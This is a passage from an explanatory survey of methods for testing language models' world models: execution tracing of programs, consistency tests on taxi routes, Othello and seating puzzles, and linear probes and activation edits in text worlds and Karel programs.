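or about one in 700,000. The model would fail long runs even if it never wrote a wrong line. The comparison with the full rollout would also change two things at once, so it couldn't show how much of the improvement came from the lines. Rahmani reports that inspection of the failures typically turned up a wrong line first, which is independent evidence that such errors are common, but gives no count.

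The two descriptions can't both be complete, and the result supports the stronger conclusion only if the paper's version is right. Anyone who repeats the test should save the exact text the model received before each prediction. Giving each of the five variables a different starting value would also help. The example prompt for the five-variable test starts with 8, 4, 7, 8 and 7, so some wrong rearrangements lead to the right values by luck.

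Even on the more favourable reading, the model needs little memory, because the state it has just written contains all the current values. Siems and colleagues avoided this in their own version by printing only part of the state, because full states "would trivialize the task". They fine-tuned a transformer with 0.6 billion parameters on runs of 64 commands, and its accuracy fell quickly as the printed values became less frequent. When each command could rearrange all five variables, it didn't learn the task at all. A linear recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, learned the task and kept working on runs longer than those in training. Rahmani's 90% therefore shows how well a model performs when it can refer back to the states it has written, and is little evidence of what a transformer can track internally.

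The model gets lines wrong even though these programs have no branches and it only has to copy each next line from the source. One possible reason is that the lines look so similar. Five variables have only 120 possible arrangements, so a program with 128 rearrangements must repeat at least one. A model that finds its place by looking for the line it has just copied could continue from the wrong occurrence of a repeated line. Rahmani doesn't test this explanation, but a tester could by adding a different comment to each line.

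### Running out of space

A model that writes the state after every line can also fail to reach the answer because the trace is too long, even if it predicts every step correctly. For example, a program might use nested loops to compare every character of a text with itself and all the later ones. For 40 characters, it makes 820 comparisons. Each takes at least two lines of the trace, and a line with its state averages about 23 tokens on CRUXEval, so the trace needs nearly 38,000 tokens.

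How often truncation happens depends on the token limit, which for CRUXEval and HumanEval is 8,000 in the paper but 32,000 in the blog post. Truncation affected 0.8% of CRUXEval problems and 4.1% of HumanEval problems, where it was almost as common as a wrong answer (4.5%).

A mistake by the model can cause a truncated trace even when the program is short. Rahmani describes one failure as an infinite loop caused by a growing list. The program loops over `numbers[index:]` and inserts each element into `numbers`. But a list slice in Python is a copy, so the loop ends after the original elements, and the correct answer has just three numbers. A correct trace would have fitted easily. The model almost certainly made a mistake about the loop and then kept writing until it ran out of space. Before blaming the token limit, a tester should check how many tokens the correct trace needs.

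### Looking for the first error

A final state can be wrong or missing because the model picked the wrong next line, represented a value badly or ran out of output space. These causes need different fixes, since more output space won't help a model find a separator in a string, and a better tokenizer won't stop it from copying the wrong line.

Since the trace contains both lines and states, an ordinary interpreter can help show which of the two is wrong. At each step, a tester can load the model's previous state into the interpreter and check whether the model's next line is the one that would run from there, and whether that line produces the state the model wrote. In the three-variable example, the last step fails the check on the line but passes the check on the state. In the *rsplit* example, the line can be right while the value after it is wrong. Comparing every step only with the true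 run would make one error look like many, because everything after the first mistake would be marked wrong.

The mix of errors depends heavily on the programs and the format. Abdollahi and colleagues labelled by hand where and why four reasoning models first went wrong in about 1,400 failures on valid inputs. Nearly half were computation errors, such as evaluating 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9, and only about 6% were errors about which branch or loop step came next. A tool that supplied reliable intermediate results corrected 58% of the computation errors. These programs came from ordinary coding problems and the models explained their steps in prose, so there was no long series of nearly identical lines to copy. The permutation test is good at exposing wrong lines partly because its arithmetic is trivial.

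### Jumping ahead and running backwards

Programmers rarely step through every line of a run. They use a debugger command to stop at a chosen line, then inspect the variables there. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict what a debugger would show after such a command. Their largest model, a fine-tuned version of Code World Model, can predict a function's return value without writing out the intermediate states, which shortens its output for long loops.

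The original Code World Model got 58.1% of CRUXEval outputs right when it had to predict the return value directly. After the debugger training, it got 77.9% right, and 83.2% when the command also named the line on which to stop. This extra gain resembles the effect of supplying the correct line in teacher forcing. Beck and colleagues think naming the line helps because the model then has to predict only the value, without also finding the right place in the program.

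Accuracy fell as the share of skipped states grew. A tester can use these jumps to narrow down where an error occurs. If the model predicts the output correctly from the true state halfway through a run, but not from the beginning, it probably has trouble with something in the first half. The shorter jump may also have been easier, so the tester should compare jumps of similar length elsewhere in the run.

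Most of the remaining errors were in the values of variables. The models predicted the next source line more reliably, whereas Rahmani found the opposite in the permutation test. Beck and colleagues trained and tested on ordinary functions and software projects, where lines differ more and values can be large or complicated.

Neural debuggers can also run backwards and predict the inputs that led to a given state. More than one answer can be correct. If a function adds two numbers and returns 7, the inputs could have been 3 and 4 or 1 and 6, and scoring by exact match would reject one of these pairs. For CRUXEval, Beck and colleagues therefore ran the function on each predicted input and checked whether it returned the required output. By this measure, the largest model was right 66.5% of the time.

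## Deciding what a simulation error shows

A wrong prediction is only indirect evidence about a language model's *world model*, which here means a structure inside the network. Suppose a model reads a description of the kitchen and the action "turn on the tap", and predicts that the cup stays empty. The model may have no rule connecting taps with cups. The cause may also be more ordinary, such as a prompt that never mentioned that the cup was in the sink, or a scoring program that failed to recognise a correct answer. A tester has to rule out such ordinary causes before attributing the error to the world model.

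### Ordinary causes and how to test for them

| Possible cause | Kitchen example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt lacked a fact | Nothing in the text gives the cup's location | Add the fact and ask again |
| The prompt lacked a rule | Taps in this game need a coin | State the rule or show an example of it |
| The calculation failed | The model multiplies the flow rate by the wrong number of seconds | Keep the rule and make the numbers trivial |
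| The format or length limit got in the way | The list of objects breaks off before the cup | Ask only whether the cup is full |
| The wording differed | "Filled with water" instead of "full" | Compare facts instead of strings |

A second attempt alone may fix some errors, as with Rahmani's rewritten programs, so the tester should also rerun the unchanged prompt and try each change on cases the model got right the first time.

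Missing facts are common outside small text games. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may be too large for one prompt, so a fixed prompt can leave out the fact that decides the outcome. In other cases, only the action itself reveals the fact. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) accounts for this when scoring predictions for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. A language model grader is told to judge the effect of the action and excuse wrong guesses about things nobody could have known beforehand. A simulator that predicts a fork in a newly opened drawer is still right about the opening if the drawer holds a spoon, but it is wrong if the environment replies "Nothing happens". Differences in wording shouldn't affect such a grader either, though it can make mistakes.

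Missing rules also seem to lower accuracy, judging by GPT-4's results without rules on the ByteSized32 games and the gains from worked examples in *From Word to World*. But a model may not follow a rule even when the prompt states it. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave open coding models the formal rules of a programming language and had them predict whether a program would run or stop with an error. Swapping or disguising the language's keywords sharply reduced accuracy, apparently because the models relied on patterns from their training. A tester can do something similar in the kitchen by stating that the taps only run while somebody holds the handle. If the model fills the cup after the player has let go, a missing rule can't explain the error.

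To isolate errors in calculation, the tester keeps the rule the same and changes the amount of work. Chen and colleagues did this with their longer inputs, and GPT-5.6 Sol made more errors on them. Most of those extra errors probably didn't come from ignorance of Python, since the model had usually handled the same code correctly on the shorter input.

Instructions about the answer can cause errors that look like ignorance. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) collected inputs that make CRUXEval's functions crash. With the benchmark's usual prompt, which calls for an output value and doesn't mention crashes, GPT-5.2 named the right error in 14.8% of cases. With an added instruction and example about errors, it named the right one in 80.6%, so the first score alone would have greatly understated its knowledge of when Python programs crash.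 However, with a prompt that covered both errors and data types, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted a crash in about 4% of the ordinary cases that it had previously got right.

### Missing or inconsistent

An error that remains after all these controls is evidence of a problem with the world model. A rule is *missing* if the model gets it wrong wherever it applies. For example, the model might leave the cup empty under the running tap, and do the same with a bowl and a kettle, however the prompt is worded. A world model is *inconsistent* if the answer depends on how the state came about or how the prompt describes it. For example, the model might fill the cup in one description of the kitchen and leave it empty in another description of the same kitchen.

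One wrong prediction can't distinguish these two problems. The tester needs several cases of the same rule and at least two histories or descriptions for each state.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned the idea of consistency into two tests. They considered worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules about which moves are possible in each one. In a taxi ride, for example, the state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, and the moves are the turns it can take.

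Let q(s) be the state that a history s leads to, and L(s) the set of continuations that the model accepts after s. A continuation is a series of further moves. The model accepts it if it gives every move a probability above some threshold, which was 1% in the main experiments. The tests are then:

- **Same state:** if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then L(s₁) = L(s₂).
- **Different states:** if q(s₁) ≠ q(s₂), then L(s₁) and L(s₂) must differ in the way that the real continuations differ.

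The different-state test relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. The theorem guarantees that for any two states, at least one continuation is possible from one but not the other, as long as the description of the world has no redundant states. For example, two street corners may both allow a turn north, but three blocks later one of the routes ends at a river.

Nobody can check every continuation, so Vafa and colleagues sampled them. For two histories that led to the same state, they took 30 continuations that the model accepted after one history and tested them after the other. The pair failed if the model rejected any of them. For histories that led to different states, they measured *recall*, the share of real differences that the model reproduced, and *precision*, the share of the model's differences that were real.

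### Taxis, Othello and seating puzzles

The taxi experiments are the Manhattan study that Quanta Magazine reported on. Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers from scratch on turn-by-turn routes, using shortest paths for one, shortest paths with simulated traffic for another and random walks for the third. They also tested two existing models of the board game Othello. The table gives the results in percent.

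| Model | Same state | Different states, precision | Different states, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Taxi, shortest paths with traffic | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| Othello, championship games | 0 | 65 | 27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 98 | 99 | 100 |

All three taxi models chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, so that measure gave no sign of these differences.

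The differences did matter once the taxi had to leave its planned route. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the model's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. When they did this for 1% of turns, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. For the random-walk model, 93% of routes were still valid with half of the turns replaced, and 51% with three quarters replaced. In Othello, when 10% of the moves were replaced, 1% of the championship model's games were valid, compared with 99% of the synthetic model's. One likely reason is that random walks and synthetic games contain many situations that a sensible driver or a good player never reaches.

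Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles with three people, three seats and clues such as "Person B is two seats away from Person C". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, yet it passed the same-state test in only 21% of cases. In the others, it judged a new statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after another set that left the same arrangements open. It also recognised only 56% of the real differences between states. The largest Qwen 1.5 model had the best same-state score, 53%, although Vafa and colleagues write in the paper's text that every model scored below 40%. All these models are now long out of date.

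### How nearly every next step can be right

Many different states allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. This program passes the same-state test, since it treats all histories alike, but it can't tell different states apart. A program that treated every history as a new state would fail the same-state test, so a tester needs both that test and one that checks whether the program distinguishes different states.

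Next-step accuracy also checks only the move the model rates most likely. A taxi model may always rank a legal turn first but give almost no probability to other legal turns that shortest paths rarely use. If it rules out a turn after one history but allows it after another that leads to the same state, it fails the same-state test. If it rules out the turn after every history, it misses real differences between states.

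Small errors also add up over a long continuation. Suppose each of the 30 sampled continuations has 30 turns. The model's probabilities then have to stay above the threshold 900 times for a pair to pass. If each one does so with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the pair passes with probability

0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41

In the actual experiment, the random-walk model scored 100% on the same-state test with continuations of one turn, and 50% with full-length ones.

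### Running the tests in a kitchen

The same tests work for a text simulator with a small change. A simulator describes what happens instead of listing the allowed moves, so the tester compares the predicted states. Take a kitchen with the tap off, an empty cup on the counter and a closed drawer, and three short histories:

- **A:** The player opens the drawer, then puts the cup in the sink.
- **B:** The player puts the cup in the sink, then opens the drawer.
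- **C:** The player opens the drawer, then puts the cup in the drawer.

A and B lead to the same state, and C leads to a different one. The next action is always "turn on the tap", which should fill the cup after A and B but leave it empty after C.

| Cup after A | Cup after B | Cup after C | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Empty | Correct and consistent in this case |
| Empty | Empty | Empty | The rule may be missing; try a bowl and a kettle |
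| Full | Full | Full | The model may fill any cup when a tap runs, wherever the cup is |
| Full | Empty | Either | The order of the actions affects the answer |
| Empty | Full | Either | The order of the actions affects the answer |
| Empty | Empty | Full | The model tells the states apart but predicts the wrong result for each |

Running the real game will show whether histories A and B end in the same state. In games with timers, they may not. If a carton of milk leaves the fridge one step earlier in one history, it may be warmer at the end of that history.

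When a model samples its answers, they can also differ by chance. If a model answers "full" 80% of the time after both A and B, the order has no effect, but one answer sampled after A will still differ from one sampled after B in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. A better test runs each prompt many times and compares the proportions, or compares the probabilities of "full" and "empty" directly.

Another useful prompt lists the final state of A and B without any history. If the model fills the cup when given the list but not after A or B, it can simulate what a running tap does to a cup in the sink but has trouble working out the state from the history.

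The tester should start with a single action, because a failure after ten actions may come from any of them. Passing this short test doesn't show that a model can sustain a long simulation, so the tester can then add more actions, such as emptying a cup over a plant. *World Agent* (2026) tested eight models on keeping a simulated world running and found that all of them were weakest at checking causal relations.

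### Rewriting programs without changing what they do

With programs, a tester can describe the same world in two ways by rewriting the code. Renaming a variable changes the text but not the output, so a consistent model should give the same answer. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, made five kinds of change to programs from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. They renamed variables, mirrored comparisons, swapped the branches of if-else statements, turned *for* loops into *while* loops and partially unrolled loops. Partial unrolling takes the last pass out of a loop and writes it separately. A loop that adds up a list of numbers becomes:

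```
while i < len(nums) - 1:
    total += nums[i]
    i += 1
if i < len(nums):
    total += nums[i]
    i += 1
```

A later version of the paper includes models from the end of 2025. Unrolling seems to ruin the predictions of every model on LiveCodeBench:

| Model | Original programs | After unrolling | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 29.6% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 29.0% | 30% |
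| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 18.4% | 29% |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 15.2% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% | 9.4% | 24% |

The drop in scores is poor evidence that unrolling loops confuses these models, because it probably results from how the scores were calculated. They are percentages of all the distinct programs in the benchmark, including programs with no suitable loop to unroll. If about 30% of the programs have such a loop and the rest count as failures, even a perfect model would score only 30%. This would also explain why such different models lost almost the same proportion of their scores, which would otherwise be odd. A fair comparison would use only the programs that exist in both versions.

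SemCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model for code, failed on about half of the original LiveCodeBench programs. For most of these (36.5% of the whole benchmark), it gave the right output for at least one rewritten version of the program. A model that lacked the relevant rule should have failed on every version, so this suggests that SemCoder applied the rule inconsistently. Some of the gain may come from having up to ten more attempts.

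Correct predictions can also be misleading. Experts read the explanations behind correct LiveCodeBench answers and judged the reasoning flawed in 55% of cases for Llama 3.2, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

Spiess and colleagues also rewrote CRUXEval's functions and found a much smaller effect on Gemini 3 Pro. Its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 95.8% with restructured code and to 98.4% with renamed variables. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to about 76% in both cases.

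GPT-5.2's drop looks like strong evidence of an inconsistent picture of Python, but the model may instead have memorised the published answers. It scored 99% on the published benchmark with the published prompt, and between 76% and 80% after a change to the code, the inputs or the instructions. It scored 76% even when Spiess and colleagues kept the original functions and inputs and only added the instructions about errors and data types to the prompt. If GPT-5.2 had memorised the answers, about 76% is closer to what it could simulate with the study's default settings, and its score fell on the rewritten code because memorisation no longer helped as much. Testing it on unpublished functions would help to decide between these explanations.

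Spiess and colleagues also ran each function on ten new inputs, and GPT-5.2 got 79.6% of these right. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have got all ten right for about 10% of the functions (0.796¹⁰). It did so for 56%, so its errors cluster in particular functions. GPT-5.2 may misunderstand an operation in those functions, or the calculation may be long. Gemini 3 Pro got all ten right for 97% of the functions.

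### A good map that the model misreads

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their taxi models were very far from having learned the true street map. They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's, so occasional random errors did not seem to explain the result.

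Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same random-walk model. They decoded the taxi's position from the model's activations for 146 pairs of routes from the same-state test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection. The failures therefore arose after the model had correctly represented where the two routes ended.

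A follow-up experiment kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. The same-state score fell from 98.3% to 16.7%, although both routes still decoded to the right intersection in 99.8% of conditions. The test was apparently measuring how difficult the rest of the ride was.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the errors occur because the network stores its map of thousands of intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their representations overlap. The signal for the current intersection becomes weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, which almost never happened in training. Another intersection can then become more active, and the model outputs a turn that would be legal there but isn't at the taxi's real position. Strengthening the correct signal or removing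 the interference prevented many of these illegal turns. Such mistakes are systematic, so Vafa and colleagues' comparison with random errors doesn't rule them out.

The model also uses this map. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model could choose the turn that led from that intersection to the destination. This worked in at least one case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

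An inconsistent simulator can therefore be using a world model that is only approximately right, or using one unreliably. Li and colleagues expect real networks to meet their definition of an internal world model only approximately. A network may also combine such a model with unreliable shortcuts, as researchers found in Othello. A failed same-state test does show that the predictions depend on something other than the state. That is a serious fault for anyone who needs a dependable simulator, even if its internal map is accurate, because the forced detours still produced illegal turns.

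Beckmann and colleagues analyzed the random-walk model in detail, and it was the best of the three taxi models on Vafa and colleagues' tests. The two models trained on shortest paths also failed to tell many states apart, and their internal maps may be much worse.

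## Reading the state of the world from a model's activations

Beckmann and colleagues found the right intersection encoded in their taxi model even where it went on to choose an illegal turn. They could do this because they read the taxi's position from the model's activations. A taxi has one position, but a text world has dozens of facts, so reading its state from a language model takes more preparation. A tester needs to:

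1. List the facts that make up the state and label each one after every action.
2. Choose a layer, and the words whose activations the probe will read.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from those activations.
4. Test the classifier on new worlds.
5. Compare it with controls that could score well even if the model hadn't worked out the state.
6. Change the activations and check whether the model's text changes to match.

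A linear classifier multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers prefer this simple probe because a more powerful one might extract the list of actions from the activations and compute the state on its own.

### Beakers and adventure games

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) were the first to apply this idea to text worlds. They studied BART and T5, language models that are tiny by current standards (139 and 220 million parameters), in TextWorld and in a simpler world called Alchemy. Alchemy has seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text states what every beaker contains, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix. They fine-tuned both models to continue such texts, then froze the weights.

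In Alchemy, the facts are the amount and colour of the liquid in each beaker. In TextWorld, they are properties, such as whether the chest is open, and relations, such as whether the key is in the chest. A TextWorld fact can be true or false, or it can be unknown, for example because the player hasn't looked inside the chest yet. The game engine doesn't record what a reader could know, so Li, Nye and Andreas trained another BART network to predict the facts from the transcript. They labelled a fact "unknown" where the prediction was uncertain, so some of the labels depend on a language model's output.

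The probe reads the output of the model's encoder, the part that processes the input. In TextWorld, it averages the activations over every mention of an object. In Alchemy, it uses the activations at the words that give the beaker's starting contents. Those words come before any pouring, but the encoders of BART and T5 process text in both directions, so the activations can reflect a later sentence that empties the beaker. A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so its activations at those words can't reflect what comes later, and the probe has to read from a later word.

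To test a fact in TextWorld, the researchers wrote it as a short sentence, ran it through the same encoder and averaged the activations into a vector e. If h is the average for the objects concerned, the probe computes

score = eᵀWh + b

once for each of the three labels and picks the highest. Training sets the values of W and b. The probe learned from games in 79 worlds, and the researchers tested it on games from nine others, which had the same rooms but different arrangements of objects.

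The table gives the results in percent. An entity (an object or a pair of objects) counts as right only if every fact about it is right, and a state counts as right only if every entity in it is right.

| Source of the prediction | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, states | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 96.9 | 53.8 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| BART | 95.2 | 48.7 | 75.0 | 7.6 |
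| T5 without fine-tuning | 94.3 | 38.9 | 74.1 | 4.3 |
| Best network without pretraining | 81.2 | 14.4 | 62.8 | 1.5 |
| Untrained network | 74.5 | 11.3 | 64.9 | 0.4 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 74.1 | 9.7 | 62.7 | 0.0 |
| Guess the most common final state | 81.8 | 1.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 |

The last two rows use no network. The untrained network has random weights, but its activations still contain some information about the input words, which a probe can learn to use. Even without fine-tuning, T5 did far better than any of these controls on whole TextWorld states, so most of the information came from its ordinary pretraining.

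### Why entity scores flatter

A probe of T5's activations scores 96.9% on TextWorld, but guessing each entity's most common final state already scores 81.8%. Many things in these games hardly ever change, and the probe's score includes all of them.

Small error rates also add up. If the probe reads each of Alchemy's seven beakers correctly with probability 0.755, independently of the others, it gets all seven right with probability

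0.755⁷ ≈ 0.14

which is almost exactly T5's score for whole states. In TextWorld, twenty independent entities at 96.9% would give about 53%. A tester who wants to know whether the activations contain a usable state should therefore look at the score for whole states first, then check which facts cause the failures. For BART in TextWorld, the probe was wrong about 11.8% of facts about which room lies in which direction, but under 0.5% of facts about whether something was open, closed or locked.

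Copying is a problem here too, as it was for GPT-4 in the text games. About 63% of the beakers in Alchemy end with the contents they started with, and the probe reads from the words that state those contents. For BART, the probe was wrong about 13.3% of the unchanged beakers and 44.6% of the changed ones. So although the overall entity score is 75%, accuracy is only about 55% on the changed beakers, whose contents the model had to work out. That is still much better than guessing that nothing has changed, which is wrong for all of them.

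### Emptying a beaker by editing activations

To test whether the models use this information, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote pairs of Alchemy texts with the same starting contents. One text in each pair described emptying the first beaker, and the other described emptying the second. In the first text's activations, the researchers replaced those at the words describing the second beaker with the activations at the same words in the other text. If the activations carry the state, they should now represent both beakers as empty, and the model shouldn't write an instruction that uses either.

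After the edit, T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers in 75.4% of cases, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% when it continued the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7% after the edit, compared with 20.4% and 16.1% for the original texts. Perfect scores weren't realistic, because even without editing, T5 wrote an instruction that used the one empty beaker in 7% to 13% of cases.

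The swap replaced all the information in the activations at those words, including any that the probe doesn't read. It is good evidence that the model's text depends on those activations, but it doesn't prove that the probe found the information that affects the text. A more precise experiment would change only what the probe reads.

### Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) made probing much better known with its results on a board game. The researchers trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million randomly played games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C4", with no description of the rules or the board.

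After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before. To check whether it had simply memorised games, the researchers trained another network without any games that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02% when tested on games that included this opening.

They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% they misclassified on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, but their error on the untrained network stayed above 25%. The activations evidently encoded the board, but not in a form that a linear probe could decode.

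In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes had performed poorly because the discs were labelled black or white. When they relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% with the original labels.

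A little algebra shows why this matters. Let v be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

colour = v × t

A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of v and t, but not their product. It can therefore read ownership perfectly and still fail on colour, even though the activations contain all the information needed to work it out.

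Both teams used their probes to edit the network's representation of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If there were N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missed. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edit also worked for boards that can't occur in a legal game, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result (0.10) by adding a multiple of the probe's own vector to the activations at each layer. This is stronger evidence than the beaker swap, since the edit follows the direction that the probe identified.

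The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which their probes could read the whole board with the layer at which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer than the board became readable, and this was more common towards the end. When few empty squares are left, most of them are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the full board. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, so the network seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

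In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text seldom improved accuracy and often reduced it. With 20,000 games, for example, Llama 2 had an error rate of 41.5% starting from its pretrained weights and 35.4% starting from scratch. All seven models were trained on Othello games before the test, so these results don't show what a general language model encodes about a world it first encounters in a prompt.

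### Pretrained models in open worlds

An Othello board always has the same 64 squares and each move is a single token, whereas a text world can introduce a new object, such as a cupboard, in any sentence. The prompt may also state many of the facts, so the informative ones to read from the activations are those that follow from an action but don't appear in the text, such as the chest being empty after the player takes the key.

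Choosing which words' activations to read can also be hard. In TextWorld, Li, Nye and Andreas read the facts about each object from mentions of a different, randomly chosen object. For T5, this lowered the entity score only from 94.6% to 93.2%, so activations at words about one object also contained information about others. In Alchemy, reading from words about the wrong beaker was barely better than guessing the most common state.

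In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a much starker effect in CodeLlama-13B, which they didn't fine-tune. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At this last word, linear probes predicted whether an object was in Box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy, against 50% for chance. Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30%, against about 12% for chance. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the facts about one box when it has to complete a sentence about that box, rather than updating a representation of all seven boxes throughout the text.

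These percentages cover only objects that the text mentions. There were 100 possible objects, and most never appear in a given text. If ten do, a probe that always answers "not in any box" is right 90% of the time. Tang and colleagues avoided this inflated accuracy by reporting the mentioned objects separately, which is good practice when probing any large world.

This result also matters for a simulator that writes out a full state. The model may collect the facts about each object only when it writes about that object, so the whole state may not be readable at any single word. In that case, the tester should probe at several points in the output.

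Reading a model's activations doesn't always require much training data. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) copied an object's activations from a TextWorld transcript into a new prompt for the same model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, and had it choose between two descriptions of the object. The model chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. This was about as accurate as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. The method is convenient for a first look, but a wrong choice may mean only that the model had trouble with the unusual prompt.

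If part of the world is hidden, a simulator needs probabilities over possible states, such as a 70% chance that the drawer holds a spoon. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes can read such probabilities from ordinary pretrained models. The models read long sequences from a random process with hidden states, and the probes predicted the correct probabilities better than they predicted shuffled or random ones. However, the activations may only encode which token is likely to come next. For one of the processes, the state probabilities and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires worlds in which two different states make the same next observation likely but lead to different results later.

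### A robot that follows a program

Training text made up of programs can leave out the intermediate states entirely. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a 350-million-parameter model on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each training example showed five grids before and after a program had run, followed by the program, but no grids from the middle of a run. The model learned to write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

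While the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard's probes predicted where the robot would be after the latest command, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The score combining the three accuracies was 63.2 for a linear probe, 79.1 for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3 for one with two.

The stronger probes may have computed part of the robot's path themselves instead of reading it from the activations. If the activations held only the starting grid and a list of commands, a capable probe could learn what the commands mean and trace the path. As a control, Jin and Rinard kept the activations but changed the meanings of the commands, recomputed the robot's path and trained new probes to predict it. A probe that only interprets a list of commands should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

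| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original meanings were always easier to read, which suggests that the model had computed something about the robot's real path. The large drops in the last column are less convincing than they look, because four of the five commands turn the robot under the changed meanings, compared with two originally, so its direction may be harder to predict. Swapping left and right avoids this problem but produces a smaller gap. That gap shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.7 as the probes get stronger, as one would expect if strong probes can interpret the commands on their own. However, it widened during training as the model's programs improved, which is hard to explain if the probe does all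 the interpreting.

Jin and Rinard also tested whether probes could predict states that the model hadn't reached yet. Two commands ahead, their strongest probe scored 77.3, while knowing the robot's current state perfectly and guessing that it would stay the same would score 75.6. The evidence that the model encodes future states is fairly weak, because the probe beat this guess only narrowly there and lost to it one command ahead, by 79.2 to 83.9.

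### World state or task success

Some recent probes on agents predict how well the agent is doing rather than the state of its world. Suppose two agents in identical kitchens have to fill a cup, and one usually succeeds while the other usually gets stuck. A probe for the world's state should give the same output for both agents, while a probe for success should give different outputs.

In the household study *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict success from a model's activations. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to play ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. From each step of a game, they let the agent continue several times and averaged its final rewards. They then used a statistical procedure to label the step as succeeding or failing, and trained the probes to predict that label. The labels did not record whether a drawer was open or where the mug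 was.

In ALFWorld, the probes were right 60% to 95% of the time, depending on the layer and the step. Every published accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which suggests only about 20 test cases for each combination of layer and step. A score of 75% would then have a standard error of about ten points, so the differences between layers mean very little. Kaur and colleagues also tried pushing the agent's activations towards "success" at the third step of ScienceWorld games, which improved its performance by 1.1%, too little to show much about how the agent works.

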